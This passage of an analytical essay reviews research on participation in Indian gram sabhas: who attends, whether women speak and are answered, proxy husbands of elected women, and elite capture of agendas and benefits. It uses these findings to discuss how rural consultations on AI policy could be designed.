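Bhanja's *A National Study on Low Participation in Gram Sabha* has a serious weakness in its choice of respondents, who included elected representatives, council officials, community leaders and self-help group members as well as ordinary voters. With about twenty people per council, these insiders could easily have made up a large part of the sample. The councils were also unusual, as 130 of them were designated "Women-Friendly" and 50 were in tribal areas under a special law. The interviewers were state-level panchayat consultants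 and a team from a project on model councils.

The results from Telangana, in the south, suggest how far this skewed the sample. Deccan Chronicle's *High awareness, gender gap in Telangana Gram Sabhas* (2026) reports that over four-fifths of the 501 respondents there had attended a gram sabha in the past year. In Karnataka, Manjula found that only a third of households had ever sent anyone. Telangana's assemblies may be better attended, but a gap this large more likely means that the interviewers tended to meet people who go to meetings. Much of what the study records about absence is therefore regular attenders' opinions of neighbours who stay away.

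Bhanja's slides give a percentage range for each barrier, with a warning that the ranges come from sorting written answers and field observations into themes and "should not be interpreted as exact survey percentages". IAS Gyan's *Gram Sabha Participation*, another guide for exam candidates, lists the ranges, including 40 to 55 percent for livelihood pressure and 25 to 35 percent for poor awareness. The ministry's figure for awareness, 16.2 percent, is well below that range, so the two must come from different counts. IAS Gyan also presents the livelihood range as the share of citizens whom wage labour and migration keep from attending, which Bhanja did not measure.

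Work certainly matters, since studies by Manjula and by Borooah and Tagat found the same from better samples. But the 55.5 percent figure is doubtful, partly because "people are busy" is the explanation that reflects least on the council. That explanation also doesn't fit well with the remedies respondents suggested. Only 10.6 percent asked for more convenient times, while nearly half wanted more publicity, though almost everyone already knew about the meetings.

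A survey in Bihar, a poor northern state, gives a very different picture because it interviewed women at home. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Survey of JEEViKA Multisectoral Convergence Initiative in Bihar, 2018* (2023) began with interviews of 2,246 women, for a study of whether women's groups could improve nutrition. Only 60 gave a reason for attending a gram sabha, and the other 2,186 explained why they had not attended. Of those 2,186, 58 percent had received no information about the meeting, 19 percent had no interest in the gram sabha, 15 percent had no interest in the issue and only 5 percent mentioned an inconvenient date or time. The women are not a representative sample of Bihar or India, and the interviews are several years older than the national study. Even so, they show that the main barrier researchers find depends heavily on whether they ask the people who stay away.

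Giving earlier notice would be an inexpensive way to improve attendance. In the 2006 survey, people who had more than a week's notice attended 5.1 meetings per term, compared with 4.75 for those who had less. This difference was larger than any between castes.

### Participation fatigue

The national study is more convincing about why people stop coming. It introduces the term "Gram Sabha Participation Fatigue", which Bhanja defines as a gradual loss of motivation after repeatedly sitting through discussions that lead to no visible action. Respondents, who could evidently give more than one cause, named a lack of transparency (45.5 percent), irrelevant discussions (42 percent), repetitive discussions (33.4 percent), lack of trust (32.7 percent), political interference (27.9 percent) and weak handling of grievances (16.2 percent).

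The skew in the sample matters less here, because people who attend are well placed to describe the meetings and officials have no reason to exaggerate complaints about their own transparency. If anything, ordinary villagers would probably have complained more. It is unclear which complaint the 42 percent figure refers to. The ministry's note attaches it to irrelevant discussions, while Civilsdaily attaches it to a lack of visible outcomes. The difference matters to organisers because choosing better topics would fix the first problem but not the second.

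In Nuh, villagers told Jha and Hussain that the council often failed to carry out the priorities in its development plan, and that this made them less willing to attend. They also said that attending made them feel that their presence "matters". Village heads answered that people ask for far more than a council can deliver quickly.

The Hindu, a national newspaper, rejected the idea of fatigue in an editorial summarised in Ease My Prep's *Yes and no* (2026). The newspaper blamed low turnout on weak gram sabhas and the denial of their right to say "no" to a project. It argued that more meetings, more supervision and new apps would further alienate working people. The two accounts differ mainly over the remedy, since one reason people tire of assemblies is that the assemblies cannot refuse a project such as a check dam. The ministry's recommendations include public reports on what officials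 did about each resolution. These would help where a council ignored a decision it could have carried out, but would do little where the assembly never had the power to decide.

### When there is nothing to hand out

A meeting about AI rules would not offer houses, pensions or ration cards, which most probably drew landless and low-caste people to the meetings in the earlier southern survey. Labourers would still lose a day's pay by coming. Unless organisers corrected for this, the people attending would probably be wealthier than those at an ordinary gram sabha.

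One way to correct this is to pay people for their time, as Stanford's forums do. Of the 60 women in Bihar who had attended a gram sabha, 31 said they went because someone gave them an incentive, and only eight because they had a right to share their views. Payment lets a labourer afford to attend, but in an open assembly it would also attract the people who heard about the money first, and these might well be relatives and friends of council members. It would work better if the organisers drew names from the electoral roll and paid those people to come.

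Organisers could also add AI to the agenda of an ordinary gram sabha on a day when the welfare list is up for review. Poor people would be there, but for the list. Few would want to discuss software after waiting an hour to ask about a pension, and a topic with no visible connection to the village would add to complaints that the meetings are irrelevant. This approach could work for a question related to the day's business, such as whether a computer should be able to remove a name from the list.

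Self-help groups could help bring people to the meeting. About 65 percent of the households in Manjula's study belonged to a local group, usually a self-help group, so invitations through these groups could quickly reach about two-thirds of a village. The remaining third, who already attend less, would hear about the meeting last.

Trust in the council would distort the answers to some AI questions more than others. It would have little effect on whether people say a voice assistant understands the local dialect, but an audience that trusts the council would probably be more in favour of the government setting the rules for AI than the village as a whole. Organisers could check this by asking the same question of a small random sample of households that stayed away.

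Haryana's experience suggests that a higher quorum won't bring in the people who stay away. Door-to-door visits have worked better. In a national campaign in April 2016, council secretaries, health workers, childcare workers and civil society groups went from house to house and held ward meetings, and participation rose significantly, according to Jha and Hussain. When the councils later tried to mobilise people by themselves, they could not repeat the increase. A consultation on AI would need as many helpers for each round, and if nobody reported back to the village, people would be harder to mobilise the next time.

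Respondents to the national study most often named migrants and young people as missing from meetings, and these are probably the villagers who use smartphones most. An evening meeting might suit young people who work during the day, but it would not help a migrant on a building site in another state, who might be easier to reach with a phone call in his own language.

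## Whether women speak and are answered

Women who attend a gram sabha may still have no influence on it. A woman may stay silent, or she may speak and have the next speaker change the subject. She may get the assembly to discuss a broken handpump but get no reply from the official who could have it repaired. Attending, speaking, setting the topic and getting a relevant reply are separate steps, and a meeting can do well on the first two and badly on the others.

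Governments usually count only attendance, because a clerk can record it in a register. Karnataka, for example, requires that women make up 30 percent of an assembly. But officials learn very little about the views of women who never speak, and women who speak but get no answer have little reason to accept the assembly's decisions.

### How to measure a reply

In *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019) measured all four steps in Tamil Nadu. They used a computer program to sort what people said, so that they could compare women's speeches with men's across many meetings. They had applied the same method in *Unheard Voices* (2017) to fifty ordinary villages and fifty others with a government project for women.

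Survey workers recorded an assembly in each village, counted the people present at regular intervals and noted who raised each issue. A survey firm then transcribed and translated the recordings. The team treated everything a person said without interruption as one speech and labelled it with the speaker's sex and position (citizen, elected politician or government employee). The hundred meetings produced 3,959 speeches, and citizens made just over half of them.

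To find out what each speech was about, the researchers used a topic model, a statistical program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same speeches. They set the number of topics at 25 but did not give the program a list of subjects. One of the resulting groups contained "water", "tank", "pipe" and "tap", and another "ration", "shop" and "month". The researchers named each topic after reading its words and some typical speeches. The program also estimates how much of each speech belongs to each topic, so a speech might be mostly about water and a little about roads.

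The researchers then looked at the next speech. If a woman spoke about water and the next speech was also about water, she had kept the meeting on her topic. If the next speaker was an official who talked about water, she had received a relevant reply. The researchers also measured how long each topic lasted.

This method detects shared vocabulary, which is a low standard for a reply. At Betagery, an engineer told a villager that the village could not refuse a check dam, and this would have counted as a reply because both were talking about dams. The president's "Agreed!" granted the villagers' request about the excavated earth, but it might not have counted because it mentions no topic. The method measures whether officials stayed on the subject, so a refusal counts as much as a promise.

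### A majority with a third of the time

Women made up 58 percent of attendees in the 2019 study but had about a third of the floor time, so the average woman had a little over a third of the time that the average man had. Parthasarathy and colleagues also found that women were less likely than men to set the agenda or to get a relevant reply from officials. Even so, they concluded that the assemblies were more than "talking shops", because citizens used them to challenge elected officials and demand information.

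Women had a smaller share of the discussion than men mainly because they spoke less often. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that women made 35 percent of all speeches in the fifty ordinary villages. Among citizens, women's speeches were only about four to seven words shorter than men's. An organiser who wants to hear more from women should therefore concentrate on getting them to start speaking. Otherwise, a summary based on the number of remarks will give men's concerns about twice the weight of women's.

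Women were probably less likely than men to get a relevant reply, but the size of the gap depends on how finely the program divides up the conversation. With 25 topics, *Unheard Voices* shows no difference between the sexes in the ordinary villages. With 30 topics, women were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely than men to get a relevant reply. Neither version puts women clearly ahead, and the 2019 study also found them at a disadvantage.

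Women in Tamil Nadu have more freedom than women in many other parts of rural India, but ethnographers have found that much of it applies only within the extended family. In a household survey of the same villages, 47 percent of married women said they were the main decision-makers on large household purchases, but only 12.5 percent said they had attended the last gram sabha. A woman may run a household's finances and still find it improper, or frightening, to question an official in front of the village. Women can also be the majority at an assembly that most women do not attend. In the ordinary villages, the women present were 8.5 percent of women voters.

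### A project that brought more women

Tamil Nadu tried to change this through self-help groups, with the Pudhu Vaazhvu Project. The state had promoted such groups since the 1990s, but they left out many of the poorest women and had few links with one another or with the village council. The project began in 2005 in 2,300 village councils in poor areas. It joined the groups in each village under a committee of ten to fifteen members drawn from every neighbourhood. The committee arranged loans and job training, helped poor people claim pensions and housing, and worked with the council, so its members had their own matters to raise at the gram sabha.

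*Unheard Voices* compared fifty project villages with the fifty ordinary ones. In one place the text gives the rise in women's share of citizens' speeches as 17 percentage points, but the regression table gives 21 to 22. The figures here come from the regression tables, except for the starting levels in the first two rows. The ranges reflect different sets of controls.

| Step | Ordinary villages | Difference in project villages |
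|---|---|---|
| Women attending | 8.5% of women voters | 7 to 10 points higher, or 58 to 80 more women |
| Women's share of citizens' speeches | 38% | 21 to 22 points higher |
| Length of women citizens' speeches, compared with men's | 4 to 7 words shorter | Relative gain of 51 to 56 words |
| Next speech keeps to the topic, women compared with men | No clear gap | No clear change |
| Relevant reply from an official, women compared with men | No clear gap | No clear change |

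The basic estimate is about 70 more women per meeting, roughly double the usual number, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 115. The estimated changes in the last two rows are close to zero, though gains of up to ten points in topic-setting or fifteen in replies are also possible.

With 30 topics, women's chance of a relevant reply improved by 11 to 13 points relative to men's. Parthasarathy and colleagues describe this as a positive effect of the project on women. But the same table shows that men in project villages were about 12 points less likely to get a relevant reply than men elsewhere. Together, the estimates imply that women in project villages got relevant replies as often as women in ordinary villages, and that the gap between the sexes disappeared because officials gave men relevant replies less often.

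The longer speeches also need careful interpretation. Project members without a government job or elected office appear to count as citizens, and one of their tasks was to tell the assembly about the project's work. Reading out a committee's accounts takes longer than complaining about a drain. The transcripts identify speakers only by sex and position, so a few confident committee members could have made many of the extra speeches. It is also unknown whether the poorest women spoke more, because the researchers did not ask speakers about their schooling or income. Doing so would have disturbed the meeting.

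### Talk about the project

In ordinary villages, women raised water, housing and education more than men did. In project villages they did not, but they spoke far more than men about loans, audits and job training. Men raised their usual subjects in both. Meetings in project villages had more speeches, about 44 compared with 35, but fewer about water (6.5 compared with 9.3) and housing (3.1 compared with 5.1). The number about education was almost the same.

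A poor woman may well care more about a loan than about a water tank, and the project gave her something definite to discuss. Parthasarathy and colleagues leave open whether the change was for the better. They worry that project business may have taken time from problems that affected everyone. They also suggest that the focus on project business is one reason women got no more replies, since other villagers may have had nothing to add about the committee's accounts.

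An AI consultation that recruited women through self-help groups would face the same risk. If the groups belonged to a scheme that was introducing an app for loans or health advice, many of the women would probably talk about using the app. Their comments would be useful to the people running the scheme, but a poor guide to whether women in the village wanted the app or were more worried about a computer system that had stopped their pensions. Organisers could reduce the problem by letting women raise any subject before the organisers introduced theirs, and by keeping the scheme's staff out of the room.

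The project also raised women's confidence more than it increased the response they received. A household survey in the same villages described problems with public services and family disputes and asked women what they would do. Women in project villages were nearly 25 percent more likely to say they would act, for example by speaking to an official. If the researchers had relied on that survey, they might have concluded that the project had given women influence. Stanford's forums depend heavily on participants' own ratings, so their transcripts are also worth checking for who set the topics and whose questions the experts answered.

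### How far matching can be trusted

The state chose the project villages by selecting districts and then blocks (groups of neighbouring village councils), largely by poverty rather than at random. The researchers had planned to compare blocks on either side of the cut-off in the state's poverty score. But officials had ignored the score where it seemed to favour better-off blocks, so this comparison was impossible.

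The researchers used matching instead. They used 2001 census data to estimate how likely each block was to receive the project, given its population, poverty, schools, banks, water supply and other characteristics. They paired each project block with the non-project block in the same district that had the closest estimate, and then paired village councils in the same way. The groups were similar but not identical. For example, 36 percent of the non-project villages had a secondary school, compared with 20 percent of the project villages.

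Matching can account only for recorded differences. The census does not show whether a village's women were already well organised or its local officials were energetic, and the officials who departed from the score may have known such things. The researchers also had no recordings from before the project, so they could not check whether women's attendance had been the same in both groups. An unrecorded difference would have to be large to explain a doubling of attendance, so the project very probably brought in more women. It is less certain that the project caused the smaller differences, such as the one in the number of speeches about water.

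The ordinary villages, like the rest of the state, also had self-help groups. The study therefore measures what the project added by linking such groups to one another and to the council. It can't show the effect of introducing self-help groups where there are none.

### When the president is a woman

The evidence on women presidents is better because the councils that must have one are chosen effectively at random. In West Bengal, officials rank the village councils in a district by an old serial number and reserve every third presidency for a woman, then reserve a different set at the next election. A village's characteristics don't affect its place in the order, so researchers can attribute later differences between reserved and unreserved councils to the reservation.

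Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, studied 161 councils in Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, and 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a much poorer district of Rajasthan. In Birbhum, women made up 9.8 percent of those at village meetings where the council presidency was reserved for women and 6.9 percent where it was not. Total attendance did not rise, so a few women had replaced a few men. In the previous six months, women had brought a request or complaint to the council in 20 percent of villages with a reserved presidency and 11 percent of the others. In Udaipur, where women were already about a quarter of those attending, reservation made no clear difference to either measure.

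These shares are also a reason not to treat Tamil Nadu as typical. Women were the majority at its meetings, while Birbhum's had about one woman for every thirteen men. An AI consultation that used the same invitation in both places would draw very different groups of people.

A woman president may make it easier for other women to speak, but the evidence is mixed. According to Parthasarathy and colleagues, *Political Reservation and Substantive Representation* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2011) found in five states that reserving the presidency for a woman made women more likely to speak but did not affect their attendance. In Tamil Nadu, women presidents had no detectable effect on women's attendance, how often they spoke or for how long. Both studies may be right, because the five-state study recorded whether women spoke at all, while the Tamil Nadu study measured how much they spoke.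 Where women already make a third of the speeches, a woman president can hardly increase the number of meetings at which some woman speaks.

In Tamil Nadu, Parthasarathy and colleagues found that women were more likely to get a relevant reply where the presidency was reserved for a woman. Reservation did not get more women to speak, however. The Pudhu Vaazhvu Project did, but it did not improve the replies they received. The organisers of a consultation need to think about who will answer questions as well as who will ask them, and having a woman chair the meeting is an easy step.

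### Water, roads and what presidents want

Reservation also changed what councils built. In Birbhum, villages with reserved presidencies averaged 23.8 new or repaired drinking water facilities over two years, compared with 14.7 elsewhere. In Udaipur the figures were 7.3 and 4.7. This matches women's requests, since they complained about water more than men did in both districts.

Roads provide a more convincing test, because women in the two districts wanted different things. In Birbhum women often worked as labourers on road projects and complained about roads slightly more than men did. In Udaipur men travelled to find work and complained about roads more than women did. In Birbhum, 41 percent of villages with reserved presidencies had roads in good condition, compared with 23 percent of other villages. In Udaipur the share was slightly lower under reserved presidencies, at 90 percent compared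 with 98 percent. A general difference between men and women as managers would not explain why the effect on roads went in opposite directions. Irrigation did not fit the pattern, because men in Birbhum asked for it far more than women did, but reserved councils built about as much of it as others.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo also found that women presidents were not better listeners, since councils with reserved presidencies were no more likely than others to build what the women of a particular village had complained about. These councils' spending was closer to women's needs in general, most likely because the presidents had the same needs. This is compatible with the better replies in Tamil Nadu, since an official can answer a question about a well without paying to build one.

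Women's interests can therefore affect a decision even when few women speak at the meeting, if someone with the same experience has the power to decide. A government writing rules on automated welfare decisions could include women who depend on ration cards in the group that drafts the rules, as well as asking others for comments. The reserved presidents in Birbhum averaged 7.1 years of schooling, compared with 9.9 for other presidents. Their villages still got more water, even though none of these presidents had known how a council worked before taking office.

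Reservation may also have slower effects. In *Powerful Women*, Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2008) used the random selection of councils to study whether quotas change public opinion of women leaders. Parthasarathy and colleagues count lower bias among voters as one of the promising results of reservation. *Quota Raj*, a paper on women's representation, cites evidence that exposure to women leaders narrowed the gap in aspirations between girls and boys by 20 to 32 percent. Girls who grow up in villages with women leaders may find it easier to speak at a gram sabha as adults.

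### Husbands who act for elected women

A husband or other male relative sometimes does an elected woman's job. Villagers call him *pradhan pati* or *sarpanch pati* ("president's husband"), even if he is her father-in-law or brother. In Birbhum, 43 percent of women in reserved presidencies told Chattopadhyay and Duflo that their husband helped them, while 13 percent of other presidents had help from a spouse.

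Husbands in Birbhum may well have handled paperwork and meetings, but on average they did not cancel out the effect of electing a woman. If they had made all the decisions, reserved councils would probably have spent their money much as other councils did. The link between reservation and women's priorities also remained when Chattopadhyay and Duflo accounted for the president's education, experience and help from a spouse.

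The problem is clearly worse in other places. After an NGO took the matter to the Supreme Court in 2023, the government appointed a committee, which reported in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Panchayati Raj's *Transforming Women's Representation and Role in Panchayati Raj Institutions* (2025), more than 1.5 million women hold elected seats in rural councils, about 46.6 percent of the total. Twenty-one states reserve half the seats for women, well above the constitutional minimum. But when the committee visited Lucknow district in Uttar Pradesh, it learned that 30 of 67 village councils had a woman president and that only two or three of these women took part in block-level meetings. Male relatives represented the rest. The block also had a woman president, and her husband chaired its meetings.

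The committee relied mainly on workshops, field visits and a study of sixteen states, and gives no national figure for how many women have a proxy. The study found proxies more common in the Hindi-speaking north and centre, less common in the south and north-east, and almost non-existent in Kerala. The committee attributes the lower rates to strong self-help groups, where women learn to run meetings and handle money. This is plausible, but the states also differ in schooling and family customs, and the study does not separate these causes.

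Some women have resisted. In Atari, also in Lucknow district, the president allows husbands to escort women members to meetings but not to speak for them. Women from the self-help groups have learned to drive auto-rickshaws and take elected women to block meetings, so the elected women no longer depend on male relatives for transport. In Hemmanahalli, in Karnataka, a woman won the presidency when it was reserved and won it again when it was open to men. Most women do not win an open seat. A seat normally stops being reserved after five years, just as its holder has learned the work, and in Chattopadhyay and Duflo's Udaipur sample only one of the 60 unreserved councils had elected a woman.

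Karnataka and Uttarakhand can disqualify an elected woman whose relative acts for her, so a woman could lose her seat because of pressure at home. State governments told the committee that they favoured fines for the men instead, and warned that any penalty must not fall on the women.

The committee also proposed an AI system that would answer elected women's questions about law and council business in their own languages. A president who can check a rule herself depends less on her husband or the council secretary. But if her husband keeps the phone, he will get the answers, and if the system gives a wrong answer about a payment, her signature will be on it. Elected women could tell the government a good deal about both risks from experience.

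Male relatives acting as proxies would be a problem for any AI consultation that relied on women office-holders to speak for rural women. In *Who Actually Governs*, Heinze notes that some members of any elected body are more central to decisions than others, and studies how far this is true of Indian women with different skills and degrees of privilege. Organisers who invited all thirty women presidents in Lucknow might mostly hear from the women's male relatives. Punjab has banned male relatives from attending official meetings on behalf of elected women, but the Ministry of Panchayati Raj reports that enforcement is weak and that relatives get round such rules by giving women written answers or sending them by message. A husband could even more easily fill in an online form in his wife's name. To find out what a woman thinks about AI, organisers would need to send somebody to talk to her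 alone, preferably another woman who speaks her language.

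## Who sets the agenda and who gains

Elite capture can happen at several points in a gram sabha. Richer, higher-caste or better-connected people can decide whether and when the village meets, set the agenda, or do most of the talking. Afterwards, they can decide who gets a house or a ration card. Control at one of these points does not guarantee control at the others. A president may run an open meeting and then give the houses to relatives, or avoid meetings and still hand out the houses fairly.

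Governments give power to villages partly because people can watch a local official more closely than a distant one. The economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee, among others, warned that in an unequal society this transfer of power may leave village decisions to the local elite. Researchers have since tested this in southern India and West Bengal, and their findings vary a good deal with which aspect they studied.

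### Whether the village meets

Elected officials largely decide how often the gram sabha, or village assembly, meets and what it covers, so they can avoid awkward questions by not holding one. In a 2002 survey of 527 villages in Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, only 77 percent had held a gram sabha in the previous year, although the law requires one everywhere (Besley, Pande and Rao 2006, *The Political Economy of Gram Panchayats in South India*). State and district officials also have some influence, because a meeting is less worth holding if they don't attend.

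Parts of Karnataka, Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu were in drought during the survey. Villages in these states were more likely than Kerala's to have held a meeting over the full year, but less likely over the last six months. Besley, Pande and Rao (2005), in *Panchayats and Resource Allocation*, suggest that leaders may have wanted to avoid complaints about drought relief. They did not test this, and families may also have been away looking for work. If they are right, villages are less likely to meet when they have more to complain about, and an official who reads only the minutes would underestimate their problems.

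### A list that nobody had proposed

Holding a gram sabha, or village assembly, does not guarantee an honest agenda. In Bihar, voters in each ward are supposed to propose works for the national rural jobs scheme, and the gram sabha then chooses among them by voice vote. Sharan's *In Bihar, gram sabha isn’t what you think it is*, an extract from a 2021 book, describes an assembly at Mahant Maniyari where the council president read out the proposals ward by ward. Some wards had nobody present, so nobody responded to their lists. When the president reached a ward whose labourers had come, they objected to every project because they had never seen the list.

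Ashish Ranjan, the activist running the meeting, pretended not to understand and scolded the labourers for rejecting their own proposals. They answered that no ward meeting had ever taken place. The ward's elected member rushed to the stage, made an incoherent speech, took the notebook out of the president's hands and left. It was raining by then, and the president used that as a reason to end the meeting.

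Sharan writes that such documents usually look perfect, with figures that add up and legible signatures. People at Mahant Maniyari caught the invented list because of unusual circumstances. The labourers had formed their own union, about a thousand of them had worked on jobs scheme projects under its banner the year before, and an outside activist was running the meeting. Even so, they could challenge the list only for the ward whose residents had come. One meeting cannot show how common invented lists are in Bihar's 8,400 councils, though Sharan thinks they are common.

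If a government or company asked village councils to send in villagers' views on AI, it could receive tidy but invented minutes. Recordings would be harder to fake, and phoning a few of the people named in the minutes would catch the crudest inventions.

### Comparing the talk with what the village wanted

To test whether an assembly is informative, a researcher needs to know what the whole village wanted, including the people who stayed at home. *Who Has Voice in a Deliberative Democracy?* (Ban, Jha and Rao, 2012) uses household interviews that provide this information for villages in the four southern states. Interviewers visited about twenty randomly chosen households in each village, always including four from the Scheduled Castes or Tribes, and asked one randomly chosen adult in each to rank the problems that needed attention. They did not offer a list, and the researchers sorted the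 answers into categories afterwards.

Field staff then taped gram sabhas in a sample of the same villages, in 2003 and again between October 2004 and February 2006. Village leaders refused to allow taping at four of the 131 meetings, which left 127. The researchers divided each transcript into paragraphs at natural pauses and searched the paragraphs for keywords on each topic. They recorded whether each topic came up and what share of the transcript's lines were in paragraphs that mentioned it. Reading every transcript and noting the topics by hand gave very similar results.

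The researchers matched each respondent to the meeting in their village and checked whether the respondent's top problem had come up. This produced 2,488 matched cases, with a household counted twice if its village had two recorded meetings.

| Problem | Respondents who ranked it first | Meetings that mentioned it | Share of transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 38% | 100% | 28% |
| Roads | 38% | 94% | 21% |
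| Electricity | 7% | 74% | 8% |
| Housing | 7% | 69% | 8% |
| Health | 5% | 72% | 9% |
| Employment | 2% | 19% | 1% |
| Education | 1% | 83% | 13% |

The shares in the last column overlap because one paragraph can mention several topics. Water and roads lead every column, so the meetings broadly followed what people told the interviewers. Education seems not to fit this pattern, but the researchers counted only the problem each person ranked first, so a parent who ranked water first and the school second counts only towards water.

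### What the comparison found

Ban and colleagues tested three possibilities from economic theory. If the meetings were "cheap talk", meaning speech that doesn't affect decisions, the topics should be unrelated to how many villagers care about them. If the rich controlled the meetings, the topics should follow the priorities of landowners and office-holders. If the meetings were useful, the topics should follow the wishes of the people whose support decides a majority vote. Theorists expect these people to be the most believable speakers because they have the least reason to mislead the majority.

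The evidence mainly supports the view that village assemblies discuss widely shared problems. A problem that a tenth of the village ranked first was about 24 percentage points more likely to come up than one that nobody else had named. Owning an extra five acres raised the chance that a person's priority came up by only 1 to 1.5 points. The chance was highest when about half the village shared the priority, and it fell when support was higher. Ban and colleagues interpret the peak as the influence of the median household, whose vote would settle a contested question. The term "median" is loose here because priorities such as water and roads have no natural order. They measured the share of the village that ranked the same problem first.

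Discussion of a problem gets shorter once more than half the village shares it, possibly because people may not spend long on a problem that everybody agrees about. The time a transcript devotes to a topic is therefore a poor measure of public support for it. In a consultation on AI, people might spend half an hour on a disputed worry and only two sentences on one that the whole village shared.

A shared priority affected the discussion more in mixed villages than in others. The 1956 state border changes that Sanyal and Rao studied left some areas in a state whose main language most local people did not speak. Villages there now have about three more castes on average, and their people agree less about what the village needs. The stronger effect in these villages is hopeful for India, because it suggests that caste divisions need not make a meeting less informative.

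### How much weight the match can bear

This is the most direct test available of whether a gram sabha is informative, because it compares the meeting with a random sample of households. But several weaknesses make the result less exact than it looks.

The survey is less likely than usual to reflect only husbands' priorities, a common worry when interviewers speak to the head of the household. Although Ban and colleagues refer to "heads of household" in places, they report that interviewers picked an adult at random, and 49 percent of respondents were women. Men and women also gave almost the same answers, with 38 percent of each putting water first. Still, interviewers spoke to only one person per household, so if a husband and wife disagreed, the survey missed one of their views.

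A more serious problem is that water came up in every meeting and roads in nearly every one, and one or the other was the top priority for three-quarters of respondents. A gram sabha that discussed water and roads out of habit would match most people's priorities even if it ignored what its villagers wanted. A stronger test would be whether villages that care more than most about housing also discuss it more. That requires comparing people who named the same problem. An earlier paper from the same project did so, but the controls listed in the 2012 paper do not include the topic.

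The peak at one half also depends on the method. It dropped to 38 percent in villages where people's priorities were more divided, and rose to about 60 percent in some comparisons between villages. The safest conclusion is that common concerns come up more often than rare ones.

More than three years also separated the interviews from the last recordings, so a village may have got its water tank in the meantime. The gap is that long whether the interviews took place in November 2001, as Ban and colleagues report, or in autumn 2002, as Besley and colleagues report for the same survey.

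This evidence concerns problems that villagers meet every day and expect the council to fix, so the survey and the meeting drew on the same short list of subjects. Most villagers would have no such list for AI and would probably adopt the organisers' words. Organisers could still copy the method at little cost by asking twenty random households in a village what worries them about computers making decisions, holding the meeting a month later, and checking how many of those worries came up.

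### Whose concerns got the time

An earlier analysis of the same recordings, Ban and Rao's *Is Deliberation Equitable?* (2009), reached a less favourable conclusion. Officials did 66 percent of the talking and villagers 34 percent. The topics that households had ranked first took up only 53 percent of the meeting time. The organisers of a meeting on AI would have to explain the subject first, so their share of the talk could easily be larger.

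Ban and Rao compared people who had named the same problem and found that villagers talked more about the priorities of those who owned more land. Owning ten more acres added 2 percentage points to the chance that the owner or another villager mentioned the owner's priority, and 0.6 points to its share of the meeting. Officials did not favour landowners in what they said. The average person had a 28 percent chance that the meeting would decide something about their top problem, and ten more acres also raised that chance by about 2.5 points.

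Landowners and the landless had different priorities. Of those with more than four acres, 45 percent put roads first and 3 percent put housing first, compared with 37 percent and 8 percent of the landless. So even a small advantage for landowners in the discussion favours roads over housing.

The priorities of Scheduled Caste and Tribe members were 3 percentage points more likely to come up than those of the higher castes, but only because officials mentioned them. Officials probably did so because many government schemes are aimed at these groups. These priorities did not get any more time. Muslims' priorities took up about 2 percentage points less of the meeting than those of similar non-Muslims. On average, a person's top problem took up 21 percent of the meeting. Muslims do not have the reserved seats that might oblige officials to raise their concerns. A government that looked only at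 caste and sex would miss this disadvantage.

Some of these outcomes are barely decisions. The researchers counted a decision in favour of a villager who asked for a second water tank at a meeting in Andhra Pradesh. The president had replied that the government had approved the money but the contractors had not started work, and promised that it would happen soon.

The two papers are compatible. Landowners had an advantage in the discussion, but the number of people who shared a problem mattered far more. The meetings gave decision-makers a reasonably good guide to a village's main concerns, but they were less fair to a Muslim family whose problem few others shared.

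### Who gets the ration card

The largest benefit that southern village councils handed out in these years was the ration card for families below the poverty line, which also gave access to housing and jobs schemes. In the four states, the card raised a farm labourer household's annual spending power by about 5 percent. The council was supposed to list poor households and have a gram sabha settle the list. Besley, Pande and Rao (2007), in *Just Rewards?*, asked 540 village politicians who made the final choice in practice. Only 9 percent named the gram sabha, and 87 percent named a council official.

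Among households in the same village with similar land, caste and schooling, a politician's household was about 8 percentage points more likely to have a card. Village politicians should have held fewer cards than their neighbours because they were better off, with an average of 5.7 acres of land compared with 2.2.

The paper explains when to expect this. It assumes that a household claims a card only if the card is worth more to it than the effort and trouble of getting one. For a poor household it is, whoever is in office, but for a rich household it isn't. Winning a council seat reduces the effort, because councillors help to run the list, so a rich councillor may then find a card worth claiming. A poor councillor gains nothing new, because the family would have claimed a card anyway. If this is right, councillors in seats reserved for disadvantaged groups should hold no more cards than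 similar neighbours. The survey results fit this prediction, since the extra cards went almost entirely to politicians in unreserved seats.

The average council area in Karnataka has about 6,500 people and roughly 1,200 households, which means about 270 cards at the survey's average rate. With one councillor for every 300 to 800 people, councillors' 8-point advantage in holding a card adds only one or two cards, less than 1 percent of the total. But councillors who held a card also tended to give fewer cards to the poor, and villagers were less satisfied with them. A councillor's own card was a sign of a badly run list, which did more harm than the extra card itself.

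### Party members and favoured villages

Some presidents also favoured members of their own party. Markussen (2010), in *Inequality and Political Clientelism*, used the same survey to look for clientelism, in which politicians exchange public benefits for political support. Among ordinary households, 42 percent of those whose head belonged to the president's party had a card, compared with 22 percent overall. Party members were often poorer than average, but they still had an advantage of 6 percentage points when Markussen compared households in the same council area with similar land, caste, education and possessions.

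About 14 percent of households belonged to the president's party. A 6-point advantage for them would account for about 4 percent of all cards, several times the share councillors took for themselves. But some families may have joined the party out of gratitude after receiving a card. Markussen tried to rule this out with a statistical technique that predicts party membership from shared background with the president. The technique put the advantage at 73 points, which is far too high to believe, so it doesn't rule this out.

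The favouritism appeared only in Kerala and Tamil Nadu. In Tamil Nadu it was about 8 points where the president belonged to the AIADMK, the party that then ran the state, and close to zero where the president belonged to its rival, the DMK. In Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh, village election ballots do not show party names, which may partly explain why Markussen found no advantage there.

Villages, like individuals, can capture benefits. Outside Kerala, the largest village in a council area is the most likely to be the president's home village. In Karnataka, Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, the president's home village had about 10 percent more council activity on roads, drains, street lights and water than the other villages in the area, according to Besley and colleagues' 2006 paper.

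Bardhan and Mookherjee found something similar in West Bengal, where their results only partly supported their warning. According to Markussen's summary, they saw few signs that the elite captured benefits within villages, but villages in areas with more poverty and inequality received less. A later study with other colleagues found no sign that people who had voted for the ruling party received more. A village assembly cannot correct unfairness between villages. The people at the meeting may share what they receive fairly and never learn that the next council received more.

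### Where capture is worse

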